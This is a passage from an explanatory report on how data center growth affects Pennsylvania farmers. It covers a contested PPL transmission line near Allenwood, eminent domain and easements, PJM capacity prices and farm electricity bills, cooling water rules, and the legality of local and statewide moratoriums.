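PNK considers the project a necessary investment to help PPL meet growing electricity demand. Some speakers in July also objected to PNK's origins in Saint Petersburg, Russia. An attorney for PNK's US arm says the Russian company neither owns nor controls it. PPL's power to condemn land does not depend on who owns its customer.

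In late October, PPL announced a preferred route that avoids preserved farms, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *PPL shifts power line route, but farmers remain concerned* (2026). About two-thirds of the route crosses state and federal land. The rest crosses private land, including farms that are not preserved. Jonah Howe, PPL's regional affairs director, said the route could still change as the utility talks to landowners.

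The new route may spare today's farms partly by crossing public land near Allenwood, some of which the valley's farmers lost in 1942. That public land includes parts of Alvira, the community that Bater cited as a warning against taking farms for a need that may not last. Snoddy made a similar comparison in July. He said the government had taken roughly 8,000 acres in the valley during World War II, and that this time a single private company would benefit.

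PNK still lacks some of the approvals it needs. Union County once owned the business park, and the covenants it attached to the parcels it sold give it a say over utilities there. In October, the county commissioners refused to approve PNK's substation because they could not judge it without details of the whole project. They then ordered most work on it to stop, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *More details for Allenwood data center proposal surface* (2026).

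On October 27, Gregg Township's supervisors approved plans for the data center with 31 conditions, including a noise study and an emergency response plan. The county commissioners voted 2–1 on December 1 to conditionally approve the substation, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Union County commissioners take next step toward data center near Allenwood* (2026). Commissioner Stacy Richards voted no because she wanted to see PNK's contract with PPL first, in case it left local customers paying for the project. PNK must still submit a land development plan to the township.

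### How a utility gets a line built

In late October PPL had only just chosen a preferred route, so it had probably not yet applied to the Public Utility Commission. A high-voltage line in Pennsylvania usually goes through these steps:

1. The utility studies the area, compares routes and picks a preferred one. In an application for another PPL line, described by the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the company based its comparison on field visits, mapping data and public input.
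2. The utility applies to the commission, which must approve overhead lines designed for more than 100,000 volts. The application explains why the line is needed, describes the alternatives and identifies the affected landowners, who receive notice.
3. The commission holds hearings if people object. Landowners can testify, or join the case as parties and question the utility's witnesses. At a hearing in November 2026 on a line through southwestern Pennsylvania, residents testified for nearly three hours, according to the Herald-Standard's *Fayette residents voice concerns at MARL hearing* (2026).
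4. The commission decides. To approve the line, it must find that there is a need for it, that it poses no unreasonable danger to the public and that it complies with laws protecting natural resources. It must also find that the line will do the least environmental harm, given the need for power, the available technology and the alternatives.
5. The utility offers to buy easements, often while the application is still pending. An easement gives it the right to build and maintain the line, but the farmer keeps the land.
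6. If an owner refuses, the utility can ask for permission to condemn the easement. The commission must find that the service is necessary or proper for the public. The utility then files a declaration of taking in the county court, where the owner can challenge the taking or the price.

Township supervisors have little control over the power line. Brett Taylor, a Washington Township supervisor who farms about 1,000 acres with a consortium, noted that local zoning does not apply to transmission lines. He and a fellow supervisor also have to abstain from votes on the project because their own farms are in the proposed corridor.

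The farmers' main legal argument would probably be that a line for one company is not for public use. Snoddy called the line PNK's "personal extension cord" and said PNK and a PPL representative had acknowledged in June that it would serve a single customer.

Pennsylvania law bans most takings for private enterprise but exempts public utilities. PPL also has a duty to provide reasonable service to customers in its territory, so the commission could well accept PNK's demand for power as a need. The farmers can cite a 2016 ruling in which the state Supreme Court struck down a law that let private companies take land for gas storage, because it did not require the public to be the main beneficiary. But that law was not limited to regulated utilities, so the precedent may not help much against PPL.

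### Why the easement does not stop the utility

State and county governments can enforce a preservation easement against a farm's owners, but the easement does not take away a utility's power of eminent domain. Snoddy's easement bars him from building a commercial solar facility on the same land that PPL wanted to cross.

Pennsylvania's Agricultural Area Security Law of 1981, which governs the preservation program, explicitly lets the owner of a preserved farm grant a right-of-way for an electric line. A farmer can therefore accept a utility's offer without violating the easement.

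The same law gives some protection from condemnation to farms in an agricultural security area, a district that farmers join voluntarily and the municipality approves. Many government bodies must get approval from a state board before they condemn farmland there. For most projects other than highways, the board can approve the taking only if it would not unreasonably harm farming in the area or if there is no reasonable and prudent alternative.

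However, a utility does not need the board's approval if the Public Utility Commission or its federal counterpart has approved the project. The legislature probably wanted to keep two agencies from deciding the same case. The commission considers land use and alternative routes, but it weighs them against the need for power, and no rule requires it to avoid preserved farms.

Preservation may make a farm cheaper to condemn. Land without development rights usually sells for less, so a payment based on market value may be smaller. BillTrack50's *PA SB1098* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would stop conservation easements from lowering a farm's valuation when it is condemned.

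### What compensation covers

PPL says a certified outside appraiser will determine the fair market value of each easement, and that it will then negotiate with the owner. If the two sides go to court, Pennsylvania law entitles the owner to the difference between the market value of the whole property before and after the taking. For example, if a farm is worth $1 million without the line and $950,000 with it, the owner is due $50,000. The compensation can cover damage to land outside the right-of-way if that damage would make buyers pay less for the farm.

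This method largely ignores the farm business, which for Bater includes the work of earlier generations, the markets built up around the farm and the family's future in farming. He argued that PPL might rank its routes very differently if it had to count the loss of these things.

He also said the line could interfere with the GPS guidance that many farmers near Allenwood use to steer their machinery, and with the drones increasingly used to apply fungicide. The GPS concern is less certain, because satellite signals use much higher frequencies than most of the radio noise from power lines, and Bater gave no measurements. But poles are still obstacles for automatically steered machinery.

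Allen Dimarco, who already has power lines on his land, said pilots and drone operators generally won't spray within 150 feet of one. A 150-foot gap on each side would rule out aerial spraying on about 36 acres per mile of line, twice the area of the right-of-way.

Taylor expected to lose $60,000 to $70,000 a year because he could no longer have fungicide and fertilizer applied from the air. Replacing that income permanently would take a payment of $1.2 million to $1.4 million at 5% interest. Taylor estimated the annual loss himself before PPL moved the route, and he may be able to recover some of it by spraying from the ground.

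Construction can also damage farmland and crops. Todd Hiller said a PPL contractor working on a different line had destroyed about five acres of his corn and left debris on his land for months. He could not plant about five more acres that year. PPL now plans to use single steel poles instead of lattice towers, which Howe said would let farmers work most of the right-of-way. Howe also said PPL and the landowners would have to settle concerns about soil compaction in their final agreements, so farmers' protection may depend on how well they negotiate.

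### Senate Bill 225

Under Senate Bill 225, owners could also claim compensation for lost goodwill. BillTrack50's *PA SB225* (2025) summarizes goodwill as the benefits a business gets from its location, reputation and similar advantages in keeping or attracting customers. The owner would have to prove that the taking caused the loss and that no other payment covered it. The condemning body could argue that the owner could have avoided the loss by relocating or taking other sensible steps. If they couldn't agree on a value, the owner would have to provide state tax returns for confidential review.

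The bill would probably help some farms much more than others. An orchard with a farm shop may depend on customers who know the place, and could lose them if a power line spoiled it. A corn grower who sells to a grain mill has less goodwill of this kind. Taylor's lost spraying would reduce his yields, but he would not necessarily lose customers. He might do better to claim the lost yield as a reduction in the value of his land, which the present law already allows.

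The Senate passed the bill 50–0 on June 10, 2025, and it moved to the House Commerce Committee that September, according to Plural Policy's *SB 225* (2025). It was still pending in the House in mid-September 2026, according to The Express' *Dush, Thompson introduce bills to protect farmers* (2026).

A search found no report that the House voted on Senate Bill 225. The two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026, and bills that had not passed by then expired, so the bill is almost certainly dead. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in 2027 and get it through both chambers. Caruso, Huangpu and White (2026), in *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session*, reported that many other measures with support from both parties were also set to fail.

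The Farm Bureau also supports the Not In My Barnyard Act, a federal bill that would stop the federal government from condemning farmland when a feasible alternative site exists. The bill would not have helped at Allenwood, because PPL's power to condemn comes from state law.

### The Transource dispute

Barron Shaw, a York County orchard owner, testified on the same panel as Bater in July. York County was part of a much longer dispute over a transmission line proposed by the company Transource. A search found no text of Shaw's testimony, but legal documents show how the dispute developed.

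PJM, the regional grid operator, selected Transource's project to relieve a bottleneck that affected electricity prices in Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia. Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission rejected the project in 2021, finding that Transource had not shown it was needed. Transource sued, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode the commission's refusal because PJM had already approved the project under federal regulation, according to *Third Circuit Upholds FERC Jurisdiction Over Regional Transmission Planning in PJM Dispute* (Phillips, Gulstone and colleagues, 2025).

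The commission then dropped out of the case, and state Attorney General Dave Sunday tried to continue it, according to Law360's *Transource Pennsylvania LLC v. Steven DeFrank, et al*. In March 2026, Sunday and the state's consumer advocate asked the US Supreme Court to step in, according to the Court's docket for *No. 25-1095* (2026). I could not find the outcome, but the ruling against the commission stands unless the Court has overturned it. It is also unclear whether Transource will build the line.

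The ruling makes it harder for Pennsylvania to refuse lines that PJM selects for the wider region, even if they cross farms and mainly benefit other states. The Allenwood line is different because PPL proposed it to connect a customer. PJM usually checks that such local projects won't harm the grid, but does not select them. So the commission could probably still reject the Allenwood line for lack of need.

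### Would a pause stop these lines?

A pause could stop the Allenwood line if it stopped the data center. Horst Lehman, a consulting engineer on the line, said in June, "We will stop the project if the data center doesn't go through." But the township has already conditionally approved PNK's plans. A pause might come too late if it covered only new projects and not the land development plan that PNK still has to submit.

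Other lines have more than one purpose. PPL Electric Utilities' *Natalie Transmission Project* (2026) describes a line in the Mount Carmel region that would connect a data center and also strengthen the grid for other growth. If a pause stopped the data center, PPL could still argue that the region needed the line. The November hearing in southwestern Pennsylvania concerned part of an interstate line to Virginia. A pause in Pennsylvania would not reduce demand from data centers in Virginia.

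Eminent domain reform would address the harm from power lines better than a moratorium. It would apply whether a line served a data center, a factory or a town, and it would not expire after a few years. But higher compensation alone would not keep lines off preserved farms, because a utility could pay more and build anyway. Senate Bill 225 did not address that problem, as Bater acknowledged in July when he called for "more teeth" in the preservation laws.

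A House bill came closer to what the Allenwood farmers wanted. LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania House Bill HB1464* (2025) lists a "determination of last resort" among its provisions, along with compensation for farm goodwill. The legislature could also end the utilities' exemption from the state board's review, at least for preserved farms. A utility would then have to show that it had no reasonable alternative before condemning one. But after the Transource ruling, such a law might not be enforceable against a line that PJM had selected.

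Stronger protection for preserved farms would also shift some of the burden to their neighbors. PPL's October route, for example, avoids every preserved farm but still crosses other farms. Near Allenwood, most of the line can run on public land. Where there is no public land nearby, a rule that protected only preserved farms could push the whole line onto farms whose owners never sold their development rights, including some with equally good soil.

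## What do data centers do to farmers' electricity bills and water?

Data centers have made electricity more expensive for Pennsylvania farmers, mainly by driving up what the whole region pays to keep enough power plants available. A dairy farm with a peak demand of 50 kilowatts now pays roughly $6,000 a year for this, compared with about $500 two years ago. Data centers probably account for somewhat less than half of the increase. Their effect on water seems smaller so far, but regulators don't see all of it. A farmer with a private well has little protection if a data center next door pumps less than the regulators' thresholds.

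### What the region pays for capacity

PJM, the regional grid operator, pays power plants for the electricity they generate and also for being available at peak demand. It buys this availability, called capacity, at auction, accepting the cheapest offers first until it has roughly enough to cover its forecast peak plus a reserve. The last offer it accepts generally sets the price for all accepted offers. When supply is tight, a small rise in the forecast can therefore raise the cost of all capacity, including the part that serves farms.

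The price rose more than ninefold in a single auction, for the delivery year that began in June 2025. Governor Josh Shapiro's office complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM. The resulting agreement capped the price for two auctions, according to S&P Global (2025). The cap now covers four auctions, and the price has reached it in all three held so far, according to PJM (2026).

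The auction prices in the table come from *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), and PJM's simulated prices without the cap come from OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

| Delivery year (June–May) | Price per megawatt-day | Simulated price without the cap | Yearly cost for a 50-kilowatt farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | $528 |
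| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | $4,926 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | $6,007 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | $6,085 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | $5,931 |

Without the cap, the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, and the farm in the table would owe about $10,100. But the cap may also prolong the shortage that led to it. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new power plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be financially viable. The auction drew only about 525 megawatts of new capacity.

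### The bill for a 50-kilowatt dairy farm

A farm's yearly capacity cost is approximately its peak demand in megawatts, times the auction price, times 365 days. For a peak of 50 kilowatts, or 0.05 megawatts:

- 2024/25: 0.05 × $28.92 × 365 = $528
- 2028/29: 0.05 × $325.00 × 365 = $5,931

The difference is about $5,400 a year, or $450 a month. Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy expects a similar proportional increase for a 10-megawatt industrial customer, from around $6,000 a month in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

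Starting from 2024/25 makes the increase look larger, because that year's price was unusually low. Three years earlier it had been $140. The 2024/25 price also applied to only part of Pennsylvania. Capacity cost around $50 or more in the center and east of the state, so the same farm there would have paid at least $900.

The formula is also an approximation. A customer's capacity charge usually depends on how much power it draws when the whole grid peaks, which may not be when the farm's own use peaks. A dairy that milks before dawn and in the evening could pay less than the formula gives, unless its barn fans run hard on the hottest afternoons. Suppliers also have to cover a share of the reserve, and they may add a margin. The formula leaves out the electricity itself, transmission and local distribution, so an elevenfold rise in the capacity price does not mean an elevenfold rise in the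 bill.

Auction prices reach farmers' bills after a delay. The price from PJM's latest auction, held in July 2026, takes effect in June 2028. In December 2026, farmers are paying the $329.17 capacity price set in July 2025, or will pay it once any fixed-price contract ends. Most of the increase has therefore already taken effect. Because of the delay, a moratorium starting in 2027 would also come too late to change the main auction prices that apply through May 2029.

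### How much of the increase comes from data centers?

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's cost to data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that the total for the last four auctions is $29.4 billion, or 46% of their cost. The monitor compares each auction's actual cost with what it would have been without existing data centers and those in PJM's forecast.

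At a 38% share, data centers would account for about $2,250 of the dairy farm's yearly cost in 2028/29, or about 40% of the increase since 2024/25. These estimates are probably a little high, because part of the $6.3 billion covers capacity that data centers will themselves use and pay for. But Bowring says data centers also raise energy and transmission costs, which are not in the capacity figures.

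Some of the data centers in the forecast may never open. In the fall of 2026, utilities in the region lowered their forecasts of demand from very large customers. As a result, an emergency power purchase that PJM had planned at 6,800 megawatts could shrink to as little as 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the new forecasts are right, the price farmers pay in 2028 will partly reflect demand that never appeared. The monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates have asked PJM to delay its December auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

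Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Full of Cold Air* that bills rose mainly because of how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. After rebuilding one of PJM's main models, they estimated that errors in it had cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells energy data to companies that follow the data center industry, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But its account and the monitor's could both be partly right. Data centers raise demand, and a badly designed auction could turn that into a bigger price increase than necessary. In that case, better auction rules would help farmers whether or not Pennsylvania paused construction.

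### When a large customer lowers rates

A data center can also make electricity cheaper for its neighbors. Much of what a utility spends on poles, lines and substations is fixed, so a new customer that needs little new equipment helps pay for what is already there.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts, and charges every customer the same amount per megawatt. A farm that uses 50 kilowatts at peak pays $5,000 a year. If a 250-megawatt data center joins without requiring new equipment, the farm's share falls to $4,000. But if the utility has to spend another $40 million a year to serve the data center and spreads that cost over all customers, the farm pays $5,600. The farm gains only if the new costs stay below $25 million a year, or if the data center pays the excess.

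In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in average retail prices. Those results come largely from years when many grids had spare capacity, and they cover all growth in demand, not just data centers. An average price can also fall because large customers, who usually pay less per kilowatt-hour, buy a bigger share of the power.

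Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that data centers were paying their full cost of service under existing rates, but that continued growth would probably raise costs for everyone. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion Energy could be paying an extra $14 to $37 a month, before inflation. The effect in Pennsylvania therefore depends on how much spare capacity is left. Some local networks may still have room for a large customer, but PJM's auctions have failed to secure enough power plants twice in a row. A farm could pay less for distribution because of a data center and still pay more overall.

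### Who pays for new lines and substations?

Utilities recover the cost of new equipment over decades through the rates they charge. If a utility builds a substation for one data center and puts the cost into general rates, farmers pay part of it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states, including Pennsylvania, had passed on more than $4 billion in connection costs from 2024 data center projects this way.

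Pennsylvania's Public Utility Commission addressed this problem in May 2026 with a model tariff, a template for the terms utilities offer very large customers. It covers customers above 50 megawatts and groups of nearby customers that together reach 100 megawatts, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026). Utility Dive reported that the utility should charge such a customer for any upgrade needed only because of that customer's connection, even if others also benefit.

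The model tariff also covers failed projects. If a developer cancels after the utility has built a $50 million substation, someone still has to pay for it. The commission wants utilities to collect deposits and other collateral upfront, and to set minimum contract terms and conditions for leaving early. Utilities should also publish information on large connection requests, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Releases Final Order Establishing First-of-Its-Kind Large Load Model Tariff Framework* (2026).

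The order comes close to the Farm Bureau's July request that developers pay for their own infrastructure, but it is guidance, and it protects farmers only once their own utility adopts similar terms. In *Pennsylvania regulators move to protect utility customers from data center costs*, Mike Zimmerman (2026) of the Environmental Defense Fund praised the order's rule on costs but saw "many remaining gaps". A single 40-megawatt data center would fall below the order's threshold. The "but for" test could also lead to disputes over lines with more than one purpose, such as PPL's Natalie project, because a developer can argue that the grid would have needed the line anyway.

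The larger gap is in capacity costs, because the state commission can tell utilities how to charge for a substation but doesn't run PJM's capacity auctions. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction. Farmers would then no longer pay for capacity that PJM bought for data centers that were never built. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) similarly urges PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. PJM had not adopted a separate auction by late November.

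### Will there be enough power?

PJM says it may have less reserve than it should. Its latest auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of the requirement for 2028/29, with a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20%. The target is meant to limit shortages to about one in ten years. The previous auction, for 2027/28, was the first in which the whole PJM region fell short. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that shortfall to a surge in data center demand and to global supply chain problems. In *The Capacity Auction Is Coming. Here’s What We’re Doing Now*, PJM's Keech says developers can build data centers two to three times faster than many kinds of power plant.

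PJM describes a shortfall as operating "with slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk," which does not necessarily mean blackouts. Storm damage to local lines causes rural outages much more often than a lack of power plants does. But a dairy farm needs power to milk cows and cool milk, so even a rare regional shortage could be costly for a farmer without a backup generator.

PJM has struggled to get its remedies approved. FERC accepted only part of its plan for an emergency purchase of capacity because of concerns over who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers who had not brought matching generation, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That ruling suggests that states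 have a real role, and Shapiro's August order includes standards on power supply.

A moratorium in Pennsylvania alone would do less for farmers' bills than the monitor's percentages might suggest, because those percentages cover data centers in all of PJM's territory. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that data center demand there could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038. In the latest auction, one price applied to the whole region, so if developers built in Ohio or Virginia instead, Pennsylvania farmers could pay much the same for capacity.

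### How much water does cooling take?

Evaporative cooling uses the most water. Water carries heat from the building to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and removes the heat. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates. Removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes around 9,400 gallons a day. A 100-megawatt data center that relied on evaporation alone all year would lose nearly a million gallons a day.

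A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes. If fans cool the liquid, as in a car radiator, the system needs very little new water, though it tends to use more electricity on hot days. But a closed loop inside the building can pass its heat to an outdoor tower that evaporates water. A developer's promise of "closed-loop cooling" is therefore little guide to water use unless the developer also explains how the heat leaves the site. Hybrid systems rely on fans for most of the year and evaporate water in hot weather.

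Amazon's Salem Township campus gets its water from Pennsylvania American Water's Berwick system, according to PA Environment Daily's *Susquehanna River Basin Commission Approves Water Withdrawal Requests* (2026). The campus's limit of 129,000 gallons a day is about what 3,700 milking cows would drink, at 35 gallons each. Evaporating that much water would remove only about 14 megawatts of heat, far less than the heat from the 106 megawatts already in operation there. Amazon must be removing most of the heat in other ways, at least on average, and the campus may also use less water than its limit allows.

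By comparison, a fully irrigated golf course can use up to half a million gallons of water a day, according to the Susquehanna River Basin Commission's *Water Use by Data Centers in the Susquehanna River Basin*. The document also warns that a single hyperscale campus with traditional cooling could evaporate more water than most communities' public systems supply.

Power plants add to this demand. In the Susquehanna basin, plants with evaporative cooling consume about 225 gallons per megawatt-hour, while dry-cooled plants consume about 3. At the higher rate, supplying a 100-megawatt data center around the clock would take 540,000 gallons a day, more than four times Amazon's limit in Salem Township. Some of that water may come from rivers far from the data center. Plants in the Delaware basin, for example, also supply power to data centers in Virginia and Ohio through the grid.

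### What the river basin commissions control

In the Susquehanna basin, a data center needs approval from the Susquehanna River Basin Commission to withdraw an average of 100,000 gallons a day or more from wells, rivers or streams, or to consume an average of 20,000 gallons a day or more from any source. Both averages are taken over 30 days. The commission's scientists check whether a withdrawal would deplete the source or harm other users, and they can require a project to stop pumping when a stream runs low. Users above the thresholds must report their water use daily, according to the commission's *Water Use and Data Centers* (2025).

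A data center that buys public water faces a lighter review. It needs no withdrawal approval, because the water company's withdrawals are already regulated, and it can get its consumption approved through something like a general permit. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission has noticed more developers choosing this option. Its executive director now requires a public hearing on every such application from a data center, according to the commission's *Public Hearing Requirement for Data Centers Seeking ABR(e) Approval*.

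The commission considers the basin a promising location for data centers and believes its rules can handle them. It offers faster reviews and lower fees to projects that save water. But it warns that most communities have no large surplus of water to sell, and that finding a new source can take many years longer than building a data center.

The Delaware basin has about 60 data centers, mostly small or medium-sized, and about nine more are planned. None has applied to the Delaware River Basin Commission, because the existing ones buy water from public systems. A new data center would have to apply only if it ran its own system and exceeded the commission's review thresholds, according to the Pennsylvania Municipal League's *River Basin Commissions and Data Centers*.

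Neither commission covers western Pennsylvania, where the Homer City, Upper Burrell and Springdale projects are. The Potomac commission, which covers part of southern Pennsylvania, does not issue permits. In these areas, the state's environmental rules and the local water supplier matter more.

### Undisclosed use and private wells

These rules leave the public with an incomplete record of how much water data centers use. A data center that consumes less than 20,000 gallons a day doesn't report to the Susquehanna commission. In the Delaware basin, a public supplier's total may not show how much a single customer uses, and the commission says only that it will seek data center figures "wherever possible." Averages can also conceal short periods of heavy use. A hybrid system that evaporated 50,000 gallons a day during a ten-day heat wave and nothing for the next 20 days would average under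 17,000 and fall below the Susquehanna threshold. Farmers also need the most water in hot, dry weather. In July, O'Brien asked the state to track the effects of data centers, which would help complete the record if the tracking included daily use at each site.

Farmers with private wells are the most exposed. A data center next door could drill its own well and consume 19,000 gallons a day without the Susquehanna commission's approval, so the commission wouldn't first check the effect on the farm's well. Some risk remains even if the data center uses public water, because a water company with unused room in its existing approvals could pump more from its wells to supply it without a new review of the withdrawal.

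The farmer's remaining option would usually be to sue, but Pennsylvania courts generally let landowners make reasonable use of the groundwater beneath their property even if this harms a neighbor's well. The farmer would also have to show that the data center, rather than a drought or another well, caused the loss. That would be very hard without measurements of their own well's level and yield from before the pumping began.

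## Would a pause be lawful, and who could impose it?

The Pennsylvania legislature could almost certainly pause data center development by law, or let local governments do so. Under current law, townships and counties have no power to impose a moratorium. Only those with zoning can take up to 180 days to correct it, which can have a similar effect. The governor could perhaps hold up some state permits, but could not stop townships from approving projects.

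### What zoning has to allow

Pennsylvania courts expect each municipality's zoning to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders. A township can confine data centers to an industrial district and limit their height and noise, but it can't exclude them altogether. This duty applies even to uses that don't suit the community, according to Franklin County's *Data Center Ordinance*.

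A township whose zoning leaves no place for data centers can end up with less control over where they are built. A landowner can challenge the zoning as exclusionary, and a court that agrees can order approval of the project on the landowner's site, which may be good farmland. Even townships that oppose data centers therefore have a reason to write rules for them.

Neighboring municipalities can share the duty to provide for a land use by adopting a joint plan. A court then considers whether the area covered by the plan, as a whole, provides for that use. A group of farming townships could in principle use such a plan to steer data centers to one old industrial site, but they would have to agree on which township takes them.

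### Why a township can't declare a moratorium

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001). In July 1995, Hellam Township in York County banned new residential subdivisions for a year while it revised its plans, and later extended the ban by two months. It also banned commercial and industrial projects that the public sewers couldn't serve. Three landowners filed plans in August 1996, about two weeks before the new rules took effect, and the township rejected them.

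The Municipalities Planning Code does not mention moratoriums, so the courts had to decide whether the power to plan implies a power to stop development in the meantime. Two lower courts thought it did, but the Supreme Court disagreed, with one justice dissenting. It held that municipalities have only the powers the legislature gives them, expressly or by implication, and that stopping development is a different power from regulating it. The length of the pause made no difference. The court told Hellam to review the landowners' plans under the old rules.

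The justices knew that many other states allow local moratoriums, but they left that choice to Pennsylvania's legislature, as the court had in a similar case in 1949.

The ruling leaves townships with a timing problem, because officials must judge a land development plan by the ordinances in force when the developer filed it. The Legal Intelligencer explained this rule in an article on a 2022 court decision about 87 acres in Franklin County. A developer who hears that stricter rules are coming can file first and avoid them. A moratorium would prevent this while a township writes its rules.

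### The 180-day substitute

The Municipalities Planning Code does give municipalities one way to gain time, called a municipal curative amendment. The municipality declares its own zoning ordinance invalid, for example because the ordinance doesn't provide for data centers. It then has 180 days to adopt a correction or reaffirm the old ordinance. During that time, it doesn't have to consider landowners' challenges based on the same flaw. It generally can't use the procedure again for 36 months.

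This works best where the old zoning doesn't allow data centers, because a developer would need to challenge the zoning to build one. If the zoning already allows them, perhaps as warehouses or light industry, a developer could argue that the township must still process an ordinary application.

Lycoming County's commissioners used the procedure in June 2026, when they declared a 1991 zoning ordinance invalid and began to amend it, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Lycoming County declares data center ordinance invalid* (2026). They held a hearing in November on the replacement, which covers 19 municipalities, according to the newspaper's *Public questions Lycoming County’s proposed data center ordinance* (2026). By then, about a month remained of the 180 days the law allows, even though the county has its own planning staff.

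Other local governments have announced 180-day pauses on a less certain legal basis. In Jefferson County, Brookville's council approved what it called a moratorium to give itself time to consider regulations (Roach, 2026, *Brookville Borough Council passes 180-day moratorium on data center development*). In August, Gregg Township, the site of the Allenwood dispute, suspended data centers for up to 180 days (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026, *Gregg Township suspends data centers for up to 180 days*). If either municipality acted without declaring its zoning invalid, a developer could cite *Naylor* against it.

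The Gregg Township suspension also shows that a pause need not work against the developer. It gave the supervisors time to consider a zoning change that PNK had requested. They approved PNK's plans in late October, well before 180 days had passed.

### Montour County's resolution

Montour County's *November 18, 2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the three commissioners voted unanimously for a 180-day moratorium on accepting, processing or approving applications, permits and rezonings for data centers. The moratorium was meant to give a planning committee time to finish a data center ordinance.

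The minutes record no declaration that the county's zoning was invalid, so the resolution looks much like the moratorium in *Naylor*. But no data center applications were pending at the time, so it is unclear who would have had reason to sue.

The moratorium also didn't stop the county from considering Talen's request to rezone farmland, although the resolution covered rezonings. The commissioners took public comment on the request at the same meeting and had already scheduled a hearing for December. In February 2026 they unanimously rejected the request, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania County Denies Rezoning Plan That Would Have Allowed a Data Center*. Local governments have wide discretion to reject rezonings, so the county could have rejected the request without a moratorium.

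Montour County's pause was due to expire around May 17, according to *Pennsylvania Moratoria* (2026), an inventory that listed no other local moratorium in the state as of April. The county replaced the pause with *Ordinance No. 1-2026* (2026), which allows data centers in the industrial district if they meet a long list of conditions. The ordinance's stated purpose is "not to prohibit Data Centers".

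Some of the conditions address farmers' concerns. A developer who doesn't use public water must map the wells within two miles and study the project's effect on nearby ones. The county can't approve a project that would harm existing wells. These rules would protect farmers from a data center that pumps too little water to need the Susquehanna River Basin Commission's approval. Developers must also pay for the infrastructure upgrades their projects need.

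The commissioners soon proposed stricter limits. Montour County's *Notice of Intent to Amend Ordinance* (2026) set a June meeting to lower the maximum building height from 80 feet to 45, not counting rooftop equipment, and to double the minimum distance from homes, schools and similar places to 1,000 feet. The ordinance covers only three townships and one borough, because the county's other municipalities handle their own zoning.

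### Municipalities without zoning

About 32% of Pennsylvania's municipalities, or roughly 820, have no zoning ordinance. They can't use the 180-day procedure because they have no ordinance to declare invalid. Unless county zoning applies, they also can't keep a data center off farmland or restrict it to an industrial district. They can still enforce rules on how a developer lays out a site, including its roads and drainage, and state agencies review permits.

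In Franklin County, for example, ten of the 22 municipalities have no zoning, and the county has none either, partly because residents oppose it. In May 2026, the commissioners added noise limits, water studies and other data center standards to the county's land development rules. But a municipality's own land development ordinance overrides the county's, and 21 of the 22 have one. The new standards therefore apply directly in only one municipality and serve as a model for the rest.

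These municipalities can adopt zoning, but it takes months of drafting and hearings, and a developer can file a plan before they finish.

In 2026 the legislature considered two bills that would give municipalities the power *Naylor* denied them. Senate Bill 1345 would let them stop new applications for up to 18 months. House Bill 2496 would let them pause for 180 days without declaring their zoning invalid, according to Senator Rosemary Brown's *Senate Committee Votes on Brown's Statewide Data Center Moratorium Amendment*. Food & Water Watch dismissed the second bill in *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill*, arguing that communities with zoning can already pause for six months. By that reasoning, the bill would mostly help communities without zoning.

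### Senate Bill 1359

A statewide pause would not depend on local powers. Democratic Senators Katie Muth and Carolyn Comitta and Republican Senator Rosemary Brown introduced Senate Bill 1359 on June 4, 2026. Muth told Grid, a Philadelphia magazine, that a second Republican, Elder Vogel, was a co-sponsor, but the bill as first printed does not list him.

The bill's text, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Statewide Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is only three pages long. It defines a hyperscale data center as a facility used primarily for electronic information services whose monthly peak demand reaches:

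- 20 megawatts, if its utility has a peak load of at least 2,500 megawatts
- 1 megawatt, if its utility is smaller

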